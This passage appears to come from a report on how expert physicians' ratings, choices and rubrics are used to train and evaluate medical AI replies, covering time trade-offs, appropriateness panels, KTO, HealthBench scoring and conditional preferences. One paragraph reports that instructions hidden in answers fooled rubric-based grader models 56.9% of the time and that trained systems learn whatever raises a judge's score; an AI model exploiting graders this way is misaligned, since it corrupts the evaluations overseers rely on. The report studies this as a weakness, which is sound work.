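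An older method had no such limit and could produce values as low as −39. It asked people to compare immediate death with some time in the bad state followed by time in full health. As *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* explains, researchers then rescaled the negative values so that the lowest was just above −1. Their formula also changed −0.4 to −0.29.

Janssen and colleagues tested the newer version on 121 people in Rotterdam. Average values ranged from 0.95 for a health state with slight mobility problems to −0.10 for the most severe state. Almost everyone understood the task, but 60% found it difficult to say exactly when the two lives were equal.

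### What the time trade-off gets wrong

The calculation assumes that every year of life counts the same. If a person gives each year 5% less weight than the one before, and six healthy years seem as good as ten in a poor state, the state's value is 0.66 rather than 0.60. In the version for states worse than dead, an answer of six years gives −0.57 rather than −0.40. Loss aversion, a reluctance to give up what one already has, raises values because people keep years they might otherwise trade. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, measured both tendencies in 150 people and used the results to correct each person's values.

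Some people don't trade at all. *What utility scores do mental health service users, healthcare professionals* reports that, in a survey of mental health service users, carers, professionals and the public, respondents gave up no years in 12% of answers and the maximum in 26%. Two health professionals gave up no time in any scenario, and two others gave up the maximum in every one. Such answers may be sincere, but they show only that a value lies at or beyond the end of the scale.

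Others may stop too early. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023), in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L*, summarize criticisms of an earlier study in England, where many answers were exactly 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1. The first few questions test all of these values except −1, which is the bottom of the scale. A person who wants to finish quickly will tend to stop at one of them.

### Combining trade-offs with choices

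Many countries ask people to do both tasks. For Norway's values, Garratt, Stavem and colleagues (2024), in *EQ-5D-5L value set for Norway*, used the answers of 1,237 people, each of whom valued ten states by time trade-off and compared seven pairs of states. The researchers then fitted one set of values, v, to both kinds of answer. The time trade-offs estimate v directly, while the choices follow

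P(A preferred to B) = σ(θ × (v(A) − v(B))),

where θ converts values into the scale of the choices. The choices help to show how much worse pain is than poor mobility, but only the time trade-offs show where zero is.

In the resulting system, each health problem subtracts a fixed amount from 1. Someone who walks normally but can't wash or dress (0.206) and has severe problems with usual activities (0.139), moderate pain (0.124) and slight anxiety (0.072) is in a state valued at 0.46. The worst state has a value of −0.453. Adding the choices cut the standard errors of the five main weights by 30% to 45%, but barely improved predictions of the time trade-off values.

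In the UK, by contrast, Rowen and colleagues planned a new study without choice tasks after critics objected to how the English study had combined the two kinds of data. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) reports the resulting values, which are based on 1,200 interviews. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the English health service on which treatments to fund, has required these values in its standard analyses for adults since August 27, 2026, according to *EQ-5D population norms for England*.

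Interviewers in both the Norwegian and the new UK study also showed people the ranking of states implied by their answers and let them flag any they would reconsider. The researchers excluded the flagged answers.

### Asking directly about death

Time trade-offs need trained interviewers, so researchers would like to find the zero through choices alone. In *Dealing with the health state 'dead' when using discrete choice experiments* (2013), Ramos-Goñi, Rivero-Arias and colleagues had 400 people in Barcelona choose between two health states and then say whether each one was worse than being dead. This is close to a dual-response design, except that people judge both options, not just the one they chose.

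About half of the participants never called any state worse than dead. Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008) explain in *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* why a logistic model can't fit such answers. The modelled chance of choosing life over death approaches 100% as the gap between their scores grows, but never reaches it, so a person who always chooses life, perhaps on principle, would need an infinite gap. In their data from older people in England, only 26% of respondents clearly fitted the model and at least 14% clearly didn't. Changing the mix of these two groups could change the estimated values of poor states from better than dead to worse than dead.

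In Barcelona, the estimates changed only slightly when the researchers left out everyone who had never called a state worse than dead. That is reassuring about the calculation, but the researchers can't tell from the remaining answers where the excluded people would put the zero.

Another approach is to vary how long people live. Pullenayegum, Jonker and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate Death*, analyzed the choices of 970 people in Trinidad and Tobago. Each person chose between two lives of equal length, and then between one of those lives and either a shorter life in full health or immediate death. The researchers calculated the value of the worst health state in four ways from the same answers:

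| | Zero set at immediate death | Zero set at no time alive |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 0.34 | −1.03 |
| Later years count for less | −0.21 | −0.54 |

The two zeros should be the same, but people disliked immediate death more than the loss of time alone would explain. Only the bottom right figure is close to −0.61, the value from time trade-offs in the same country. The same choices can therefore make the worst state look quite tolerable or much worse than death, depending on two decisions by the analyst.

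### What carries over to experts

Most of these respondents were patients or members of the public. Even in the lung cancer review, only 5 of the 18 studies included physicians. The rate at which diabetes patients refuse a lifestyle program can't be used to estimate how often physicians would reject both AI replies.

Patients and physicians also refuse for different reasons. A patient who declines a program knows best whether they want it, so it is reasonable for a survey to average patients' wishes. A physician who rejects a reply because it omits a stroke warning applies a standard that colleagues can check. If one physician in five notices the omission, the average verdict is a poor measure of whether the reply is safe.

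The missing zero, however, is a matter of algebra, so it affects experts' choices as much as anyone's. Experts who always give the same answer are a problem too. A physician who accepts every reply in a set shows only that their threshold is below all of them. Developers should therefore include some replies that are clearly good enough and some that clearly aren't.

An expert's threshold may also depend on whom the decision is for. Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2020), in *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors*, found that people in the UK on average rated the worst health state as worse than dead for themselves, but about equal to dead for a 10-year-old child. The two descriptions were worded slightly differently, which may explain part of the gap. Physicians might accept a brief reply for a colleague that they would reject for a frightened patient, so the question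 should include the reply's intended reader.

Developers who need to know how good a reply is, not just whether it passes, could borrow the idea of trading time. Suppose a physician takes five minutes to write a reply from scratch. A draft that needs two minutes of corrections saves three of those five minutes, so its value is 0.6. A draft that takes five minutes to fix has a value of 0, and one that takes six has a value of −0.2. This scale has a meaningful zero, but it measures convenience better than safety, because a dangerous error may take only seconds to correct once someone has noticed it.

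## Ratings and rubrics

A physician can judge a draft on its own by rating it out of nine or by estimating how many minutes of correction it needs. Suppose she gives a 2 to the reply that tells the dabigatran patient to stop taking the drug 10 days before the colonoscopy, and a 1 to the reply that says 30 days. Her ratings rank the replies in the same order as a comparison would, but they also show that the gap is small and that both replies are near the bottom of the scale. Both would be rejected if a reply needed at least a 7 to be fit to send.

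This works only if a 7 means much the same to every physician, now and in six months. Medical researchers have worked on that problem since the 1980s.

### A panel that can reject both procedures

Researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) wanted to know how many patients had unnecessary procedures and how many missed necessary ones. Clinical trials cover too few kinds of patient to answer this, so the researchers combined published evidence with the judgment of expert panels. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the method.

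A research team reviews the evidence and writes a list of "indications", each of which describes one type of patient in detail. For every indication, each panelist rates the procedure from 1, if the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, to 9, if the benefits greatly outweigh the harms. Panelists first do this alone. Then they meet, see how the group's ratings are spread, discuss them and rate everything again. Nobody pushes them to agree. The final ratings put the procedure in one of three categories:

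- Appropriate: the median is 7 to 9, without disagreement.
- Uncertain: the median is 4 to 6, or the panel disagrees.
- Inappropriate: the median is 1 to 3, without disagreement.

In a panel of nine, disagreement usually means that at least three ratings fall between 1 and 3 and at least three between 7 and 9.

Suppose a patient has mild chest pain, one narrowed minor artery and a normal stress test. The panel considers angioplasty, which widens the artery with a balloon, and bypass surgery. The nine panelists give these ratings:

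| Panelist | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angioplasty | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bypass surgery | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The patient should have neither procedure, because both are inappropriate. But all nine panelists rate angioplasty higher, so they would all choose it if forced to pick one.

Health services can use such categories to check what their doctors do. In *Appropriateness of Percutaneous Coronary Interventions in Patients With Stable Coronary Artery Disease*, Hess, Kini and colleagues (2020) applied cardiologists' criteria to 2,611 non-emergency angioplasty-type procedures in US veterans' hospitals. They classified 29.8% as appropriate, 59.8% as "may be appropriate" and 10.4% as "rarely appropriate". Comparing angioplasty with bypass surgery could not have produced the 10.4% figure.

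The middle of the scale is less informative. Fitch and colleagues explain that a 5 can mean that harms and benefits are about equal or that the panelist can't judge. Nine panelists who all see an even balance therefore produce the same result as nine who can't judge, and they fall in the same category as a panel split between 1s and 9s. Some forms separate a few of these cases. *Appropriateness rating*, a guide to imaging criteria, reports a split committee as a 5 but adds "with disagreement". The form for scoring consultations in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) has five points and a separate "Cannot rate" box, though that box also covers questions that don't apply.

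The rule for disagreement can also change the verdict. In an example from the manual, 12 panelists give two 1s, two 2s, four 3s, three 7s and an 8. The median is 3, but four ratings at each end count as disagreement in a panel of this size, so the procedure is uncertain. A newer rule takes the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings and finds disagreement only if it is greater than

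2.35 + 1.5 × (distance between 5 and the midpoint of those percentiles).

The percentiles here are 2.3 and 5.8. The gap of 3.5 is below the limit of 3.78, so under the newer rule the panel doesn't disagree, and the procedure is inappropriate. A developer who uses a panel likewise has to decide how much dissent to allow before a verdict no longer stands.

### Scales that differ between people

Examiners who agree about which essay is better may still give different marks, and a two-round panel reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. The standard formula for pooled ratings gives about 0.81 for the average of three professors. Pooling works well when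 the same people rate everything. If different physicians rate each reply, one reply may score higher only because it went to more lenient physicians.

A developer can correct for leniency by subtracting each physician's average rating from their scores, then adding back the whole panel's average to keep the overall level. This assumes that each physician saw replies of similar quality, and it doesn't help if the whole panel grows stricter over time. Examination boards check for that by hiding scripts with known scores among the new ones, and developers can similarly keep some unchanged pairs in use.

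### Why ratings and choices can reverse

If ratings and choices expressed the same opinion, people would choose the option they rated higher, apart from occasional slips. Psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people depart from this in a predictable direction. One of their pairs of bets was:

- a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1
- a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2.

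The average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. People often choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. A common explanation is that people focus more on the dollar amounts when naming a price and more on the chance of winning when choosing.

In that experiment people answered two different questions. Christopher Hsee found in 1996 that a reversal can occur even when the question stays the same, if people see the options separately. Hsee asked how much people would pay for used music dictionaries:

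| | Seen together | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $27 | $20 |
| 10,000 entries, like new | $19 | $24 |

Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. When people see two dictionaries side by side, they can easily judge the number of entries, and it matters more to them than the cover. Hsee's evaluability hypothesis is that a feature counts for less when people evaluate each option separately if the feature is hard to judge without a comparison.

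A physician who reads one reply about dabigatran may notice an awkward sentence but miss that the reply doesn't say when to restart the drug. If a second reply does say, the omission becomes obvious. Rating panels show a related effect. *The consistency of panelists' appropriateness ratings* checked whether experts rated related rectal cancer scenarios in a clinically logical way. After the panel met, 2.25% of the ratings for scenarios before surgery were still inconsistent, but there were no inconsistencies when both scenarios in a pair were on the same page.

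This favors showing experts several replies at once, even when they rate each one. But comparison doesn't reveal a flaw that all the replies share, and it can exaggerate differences that don't matter in use. A patient reads only one reply, so an expert judging whether the patient will find it clear is closer to the patient's position when seeing it alone. A second reply or a checklist helps the expert judge whether the medical content is complete.

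### The same AI answers, rated and compared

HelpSteer2-Preference is one of two datasets that let researchers compare ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same AI responses. Annotators rated two responses on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, then said which was better and by how much. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the strength of the preference. But in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response. A five-point scale is too coarse to record these differences, and the problem will grow if AI systems improve and most of their responses are rated near the top.

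Reward models trained on ratings and on pairwise preferences did about equally well. On RewardBench, a test of whether a model scores the better of two responses higher, the best model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. A standard Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences scored 91.5, and one that gave more weight to stronger preferences scored 92.7. Training the ratings model further on the weighted preferences raised its score to 93.7. The researchers conclude that the format of the data matters less than using all the information the data contains.

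RewardBench tests only whether a model puts two responses in the right order, so it doesn't measure whether a ratings model correctly scores how helpful each one is. Scores from the ratings model mostly stay between 0 (unhelpful) and 4 (perfectly helpful). Scores from the researchers' best Bradley–Terry model ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on the benchmark, and zero has no fixed meaning on that scale. A developer can therefore use a cutoff such as 3 to discard weak responses with the ratings model, but not with the Bradley–Terry model.

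The correlation of 0.90 probably overstates how well the formats agree, because annotators had both responses in front of them when they gave the ratings and stated their preference immediately afterward. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students rated single responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in 720 pairs. The correlation between the two sets of answers was only 0.55. In about 12% of cases, a student preferred one response but had rated the other higher.

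Neither format was clearly more reliable. Agreement between students, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for preferences. Students who disagreed strongly about a pair in one format usually didn't disagree strongly about it in the other.

Nobody repeated a task in the same format, so the 12% can't simply be treated as preference reversals. Some students might have contradicted themselves just as often if they had made the same comparison twice. The instructions also left "quality" undefined, so a student could have thought mainly about safety on one occasion and helpfulness on the other. The study does show that a developer can't assume ratings and preferences are interchangeable, even when they come from the same people.

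### Approving or rejecting one answer

The simplest rating is yes or no. A physician reads one reply and says whether it is fit to send. This takes little effort, doesn't require a second reply, and matches what many clinicians already do when they accept or discard a draft.

A developer can fit a reward model to these labels with

P(approve) = σ(s),

where s is the reply's score. As with an outside option, the scale has a meaningful zero: at a score of 0, half of the physicians would approve the reply. At a score of 2, 88% would.

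It is also possible to train a language model on the labels directly. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2024, which they called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, or KTO. For each labeled reply, let

r = log(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model).

The method also estimates z, the average of r over the replies that the model now writes. It then tries to increase

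σ(β(r − z)) for an approved reply, and
σ(β(z − r)) for a rejected reply,

where β controls how sharply the values respond. Approved replies become more likely relative to the average, and rejected ones less likely. A physician who rejects both the 10-day and the 30-day reply therefore makes both less likely, which a forced choice can't do.

But z measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, not where the physician's threshold lies, so it doesn't show whether a new reply is fit to send. A developer who needs to know that still has to fit a separate model to the labels.

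Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat training on pairs for models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In their main tests, they made the labels by splitting existing pairs, counting the preferred reply as approved and the other as rejected, so the less bad of two dangerous replies counted as approved. The results are good evidence that the method can learn from single labels, but they don't show how much more a model would learn if experts had approved or rejected each reply themselves.

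Yes-or-no labels also create many ties. A barely acceptable reply and an excellent one both get a yes, so once most replies pass, the labels no longer show which are better.

### Scoring an answer against a list

A physician who rejects a reply may have good reasons that a single label doesn't record. A rubric lists those reasons in advance. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is a well-known medical example. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, says 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. The benchmark has 5,000 health conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, about ten per conversation.

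Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. A language model reads the AI system's reply and decides, separately for each criterion, whether the reply meets it. The score for one conversation is

(points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (total positive points available).

A rubric for the dabigatran question might look like the one below. The long reply covers everything, but it tells the patient to stop taking the drug 10 days ahead. The short reply says to keep taking it until the clinic has checked the patient's kidneys and called with a date.

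| Criterion | Points | Long reply | Short reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that timing depends on kidney function | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Warns that stopping raises the risk of a stroke | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Has the clinic confirm the date | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Explains the bleeding risk | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Says when to restart | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tells the patient to stop 10 or more days ahead | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Score | out of 30 | 22 (73%) | 15 (50%) |

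A developer learns much more from this table than from a single rating, because each verdict identifies something in the reply that another expert can check. But the total wrongly ranks the long reply above the short one, even though a physician could send the short reply and would have to stop the long one.

### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers also train AI systems on rubric scores. The system writes several replies to a question, a judge model scores each one against the rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported relative gains of up to about 30% on HealthBench over training on a judge's overall rating. In its best version, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one score, rather than a program adding up points for each item.

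Their training algorithm compares each reply with the average for its group. If four replies score 10%, 10%, 10% and 20%, the last one becomes more likely, just as it would if the scores were 70%, 70%, 70% and 80%. A rubric measures the level of each reply, but this kind of training mostly uses the differences between replies. The level is still useful for deciding whether the finished system is good enough.

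Writing the criteria takes a lot of expert time. Nagl cites a Chinese legal benchmark that needed about three expert hours per item. *Health-SCORE* (2026) contrasts such case-specific rubrics with general ones, which are easier to scale but often don't cover errors that depend on context. Language models can write case-specific rubrics with little expert time, but Nagl's review finds that these aren't as good as the ones experts write.

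Training can also expose a judge's weaknesses, because the system learns whatever raises its score. Nagl reports that attacks using instructions hidden in an answer succeeded 56.9% of the time on average across several rubric-based graders. In a separate test, Nagl and coauthors found that prompts tuned on a strict judge became fitted to how that judge scores, while prompts tuned on a lenient judge transferred better to other judges.

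### Do rubrics capture expertise?

There is good evidence that rubrics capture some of an expert's judgment. Nagl describes a German mock law exam where the spread between human graders was 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 with one. On four American law finals, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it didn't. On the 34 HealthBench criteria with the strongest support among physicians, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

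These results show that people and models can apply a rubric consistently, but the criteria may still miss what an expert would notice. In a Polish study that Nagl reviews, a judge model given an examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis scored three AI-written judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. The committee had scored them between 8 and 37, failing all three for fundamental errors.

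The long dabigatran reply passes for a similar reason. Its good points outweigh a dangerous instruction, and even HealthBench's largest penalty, −10, would leave it with 67%. A better design lists errors that fail a reply regardless of its total score. PhysicianBench, a test of AI agents that work with medical records, does something like this. A run succeeds only if it passes both the rubric and the automatic checks of the medical record (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

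Heavy penalties cause a different problem in averages. If a conversation has one criterion worth 5 points and another worth −10, a reply that misses the first and triggers the second scores −10/5, or −200%. In an average, that reply cancels out two perfect ones. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) notes that HealthBench limits only the final average to between 0% and 100%, not each conversation's score.

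*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese benchmark with 30 yes-or-no criteria per case. A response gets no credit until it meets 10 criteria, and each further one adds credit. Eleven AI models met 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria but scored 17.8% to 32.9% under this rule.

The rule stops a response from earning credit for a few scattered facts, but it can favor an erratic system. A system that meets 15 criteria in every case scores 29%, while one that meets 5 in half the cases and 25 in the other half scores 38%, although it falls short with half the patients. Because every criterion counts equally, a response can also reach 10 while omitting a vital warning. Zheng and colleagues leave weighting the criteria and penalizing unsafe advice to future work.

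Rubrics also work badly for good answers that the rubric's writers didn't foresee. The short dabigatran reply loses 8 points for leaving out the stroke warning and 3 for not saying when to restart, although the patient isn't stopping the drug yet. Nagl describes the same problem in law, where a defensible answer to one question can make the next question irrelevant. Leaving the total unchanged penalizes the candidate for skipping steps they didn't need, but removing the points for those steps can give full marks for much less work, so an examiner has to decide what is fair. None of the automatic legal graders Nagl reviewed had been tested on such alternative solutions.

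Physicians do poorly on these rubrics. Replies they wrote without AI scored 13% on HealthBench, compared with 49% for the April 2025 models. In ClinConsensus, physicians' answers met 34% of the criteria when other physicians graded them. The scores alone don't explain why. The physicians may have left out things that patients would have wanted to know, or they may have written brief replies that patients could easily follow. Such replies would lose many points on HealthBench, where 39% of the criteria concern completeness and only 8% concern communication.

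Ratings are also subject to the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the scores for separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920 after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique and character were implausibly similar. Law graders give higher marks to longer answers, neater handwriting and more legal jargon, and Nagl notes that seeing an earlier grade also influences them. HealthBench's judge assesses each criterion separately, which keeps one verdict from influencing the next, but fluent writing may still make a reply seem to meet every criterion better. The newer HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length.

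Judge models also differ in the scales they use. When *MeditronFO* (2026) used a different judge to grade the same AI system, the HealthBench score was 16.3 points higher than the official one, and 27.4 points higher on the hardest questions. Another judge agreed with individual physicians slightly better than other physicians did on the 34 widely supported criteria, but its overall score was still 6.9 points too high. A hospital that requires a score of 60% therefore has to specify the judge as well as the rubric.

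Nagl suggests reserving up to a tenth of the points for sound solutions that nobody foresaw, with a written reason for each award, and sending unexpected answers to the examiner. A physician using the dabigatran rubric could mark a criterion "doesn't apply here", or fail a reply for an error the rubric doesn't list, and write down why. If several physicians give the same reason, the developer should include it in the next version of the rubric and then rescore the earlier replies.

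## Preferences that depend on facts the question leaves out

Suppose a physician must choose between two replies about the timing of dabigatran, one that says two days and one that says four. The physician prefers two days if the patient's kidneys are healthy and four if they are weak. These are conditional preferences, because each holds only if some further fact is true. A choice between the two replies can't record that condition, but a rubric can include credit for saying that the timing depends on kidney function.

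This physician knows the right answer for each kind of patient but doesn't know which kind wrote the message. A blood test would tell her, but it wouldn't help a physician who can't weigh thoroughness against clarity.

### A notation for "it depends"

*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) describes a compact way to write down such preferences, called a conditional preference network, or CP-net. For each feature of a decision, a person first names the other features that could change their preference, called the feature's "parents". They then rank the feature's options in a table with one row for each combination of the parents' values. The CP-net consists of these tables and a diagram with arrows from parents to the features they affect. In one of the paper's examples, a diner wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup, so soup is the parent of wine.

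A treatment decision can have the same structure. A doctor treating a blood clot in a deep vein can prescribe a direct oral anticoagulant (DOAC), the newer class of blood thinner that includes dabigatran, or an older drug such as warfarin. The American College of Cardiology's *ASH Venous Thromboembolism Guidelines* (2020), a summary of advice from the American Society of Hematology, lists DOACs as the preferred treatment for most patients. One exception is patients with antiphospholipid syndrome, an autoimmune disorder that causes repeated clots. *Challenges and Opportunities of Direct Oral Anticoagulant (DOAC) Therapy*, a review, reports that patients with the syndrome who took DOACs in randomized trials had higher odds of arterial clots, particularly strokes, than those who took warfarin-type drugs. Patients on warfarin also need regular blood tests to get the dose right, which the doctor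 has to plan.

| Feature | Value of its parent | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | No antiphospholipid syndrome | DOAC over warfarin |
| Drug | Antiphospholipid syndrome | Warfarin over DOAC |
| Clotting tests | DOAC | No routine tests over regular tests |
| Clotting tests | Warfarin | Regular tests over no routine tests |

Once the doctor knows whether the patient has the syndrome, the table gives the best plan. A patient without it gets a DOAC and no routine tests, and a patient with it gets warfarin and regular tests. A forced choice between the two drugs would record the preference from one of the first two rows, but not which row.

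Each row in a CP-net compares options with everything else held equal. Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who said while shopping for a living-room table that a round one is better than a square one. He meant tables of similar height, wood and price. So although a CP-net can record a preference that depends on the patient's kidneys, it doesn't record trade-offs. If a physician prefers thorough replies to brief ones and clear replies to technical ones, the CP-net doesn't show whether the physician prefers a thorough, technical reply to a brief, clear one.

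The tables can also get long. Each yes-or-no parent doubles the number of rows, so a preference with ten such parents needs 1,024. Experts may also disagree about a row even when the facts are given. For cancer patients whose kidneys filter less than 30 mL of blood per minute, *Anticoagulation for Cancer Patients in Special Situations* reports that some guidelines discourage DOACs and others don't address them, while the official product information permits them. Stating the patient's kidney function in the comparison would at least show that the experts disagree about the treatment rather than imagining different patients.

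### A majority can be wrong for an identifiable group

Suppose 80% of the patients who ask about dabigatran have healthy kidneys and 20% have weak ones. A hundred physicians compare the two-day reply, A, with the four-day reply, B. Nobody tells them about the patient's kidneys, so 80 picture healthy kidneys and pick A, and 20 picture weak kidneys and pick B.

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these answers scores A higher than B by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. A system that always gives the higher-scoring reply will tell every patient to stop two days ahead. That is wrong for one patient in five, even though all 100 physicians would have chosen B for those patients if they had seen kidney test results.

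The vote also doesn't reflect how much harm each mistake does. Suppose a patient with weak kidneys suffers 10 units of harm from going into the procedure with too much of the drug in the blood, and a patient with healthy kidneys suffers 1 unit from stopping the drug two days too early.

| Advice given to 100 patients | Harm to the 80 with healthy kidneys | Harm to the 20 with weak kidneys | Total |
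|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Always B | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| A or B according to kidney function | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reply that lost by 80 to 20 does less than half as much harm as the winner. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) explains this kind of result with an earlier finding that Bradley–Terry training combines preferences across hidden circumstances by the Borda rule, a voting method that counts how many rivals an option beats and ignores how much better it is. With only two options, the rule amounts to a majority vote.

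Physicians might consider the harm themselves and all pick B as the safer guess. The dataset would then show unanimous support for B, even though neither forced answer is right for both groups. The 80 patients with healthy kidneys would wait two days longer than necessary for protection against stroke.

Whether a developer should add the missing fact to the comparison depends on what information the AI system will have when it answers patients. If it can read the medical record, the developer should show kidney function to the physicians and include it in the reward model's input. If only the physicians were shown it, the reward model would be trained on contradictory labels for what looks like the same question. If the system can't read the record, the best reply will usually ask about the patient's kidneys or send the patient to someone who can check, so the comparison should include a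 reply that does one of these.

### How clinical guidelines say "it depends"

Guideline panels must advise on patients they will never meet. Many use GRADE, a system in which each recommendation has a strength as well as a direction. In *GRADE guidelines*, Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues (2013) explain that a panel makes a strong recommendation when it believes that all or almost all informed people would choose the treatment. Folate supplements before and during pregnancy are an example, because they are cheap, have no proven adverse effects and prevent serious birth defects.

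A panel makes a weak recommendation when it believes that most informed people would choose the treatment but a substantial number would not. For instance, most women with early breast cancer would choose additional chemotherapy, but some would decide that a small chance of longer survival doesn't justify the side effects. Readers can wrongly think that "weak" describes the evidence or that they may ignore the advice, so panels can also call these recommendations "conditional". They may depend on the patient's values, the resources available or the setting.

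*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) gives the current criteria. For decisions about individual patients, a panel mainly considers the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and patients' values and preferences. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary and matter most in decisions for whole populations. The recommendation is strong if the good consequences clearly outweigh the bad ones and conditional if the balance is less clear. Recommendations based on low-certainty evidence should be conditional except in special circumstances. The *UK clinical guideline for the prevention and treatment of osteoporosis* adds that a conditional recommendation is more likely when patients' values vary more or the treatment costs more.

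| | Strong recommendation | Conditional recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choice of informed patients | Nearly all choose the same | Most choose the same, but many don't |
| What the clinician should do | Help the patient overcome barriers to following it | Spend more time finding out what this patient values, perhaps with a decision aid |
| Use in judging quality of care | Suitable | Suitable only for checking that patients were well informed and helped to decide |

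Stating the condition can also explain an apparent contradiction. Andrews and colleagues describe two panels that used the same trial to compare aspirin with clopidogrel, a more expensive drug that also prevents clots. The stroke panel recommended clopidogrel, and the panel on diseased leg arteries recommended aspirin. Without the panels' reasons, this would have looked like a disagreement about the drugs. The stroke panel wrote that it placed a high value on a small reduction in strokes and a low value on saving money, while the other panel put more weight on not spending a lot for small benefits.

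Developers could use the same format for AI replies. A physician could pick A and add "strong" if it suits nearly every patient who might have sent the message, or "conditional" if it suits most of them. The physician should also name the condition, because "conditional" can mean different things. The European guideline *Diagnosis and Management of Infectious Encephalitis in Adults* uses it both when the balance could vary substantially between clinical situations and when the balance is simply close. The hematologists' panel made its preference for DOACs conditional and listed the kidney, liver and immune disorders for which it might not hold.

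Experts may also avoid the weaker label even when it is available. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* found that 160 of 289 strong recommendations rested on evidence that warranted low or very low confidence. Panel members interviewed for *A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* gave reasons that included political considerations and doubts that conditional, or weak, recommendations are useful. The Guidelines International Network's *Strength of the recommendation* cites research in which weak recommendations provoked strong negative reactions from the public. Physicians who label AI replies have less reason to worry about politics, but they may still prefer to sound sure.

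### Missing facts and physicians' disagreements

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines how much of experts' disagreement comes from missing facts. It uses 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, each on whether an AI reply meets one criterion, such as those in the rubrics described earlier. At least two physicians judged every combination of reply and criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations.

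The researchers first estimated how much of the variation in the verdicts came from each source. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, because some criteria were easier to meet than others. The physician accounted for only 2.4%. These physicians were about equally strict, whereas differences in strictness had a large effect on how eye specialists diagnosed plus disease. The remaining 81.8% came from the combination of question, reply and criterion, or from chance. The criterion explained even less of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, only 3.6% to 6.9%.

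A separate group of physicians had already sorted some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Uncertainty was "reducible" if it came from missing context or ambiguous wording, which the person asking could fix, and "irreducible" if nobody in medicine knew the answer.

| Uncertainty in the question | Replies and criteria judged | Disagreement | Odds of disagreement compared with no uncertainty |
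|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only irreducible | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Physicians disagreed no more often than usual when medicine had no firm answer, perhaps because they could agree that a good reply should say so. They disagreed about twice as often when the question was incomplete or ambiguous. The difference was smaller under a second set of labels, which recorded whether a question gave enough context. Physicians disagreed 35.3% of the time when it didn't and 25.8% of the time when it did.

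Borgohain and Mariathas point out that the type of uncertainty explains only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, which mainly means that it is a poor guide to whether physicians will disagree about any particular reply. Clearer questions might still reduce the total. The table implies about 1,640 disagreements, and if clearer questions lowered the rate in the last row from 28.0% to 13.2%, about 510 of them, or 31%, would disappear. This would be a worthwhile improvement, though most of the disagreements would remain.

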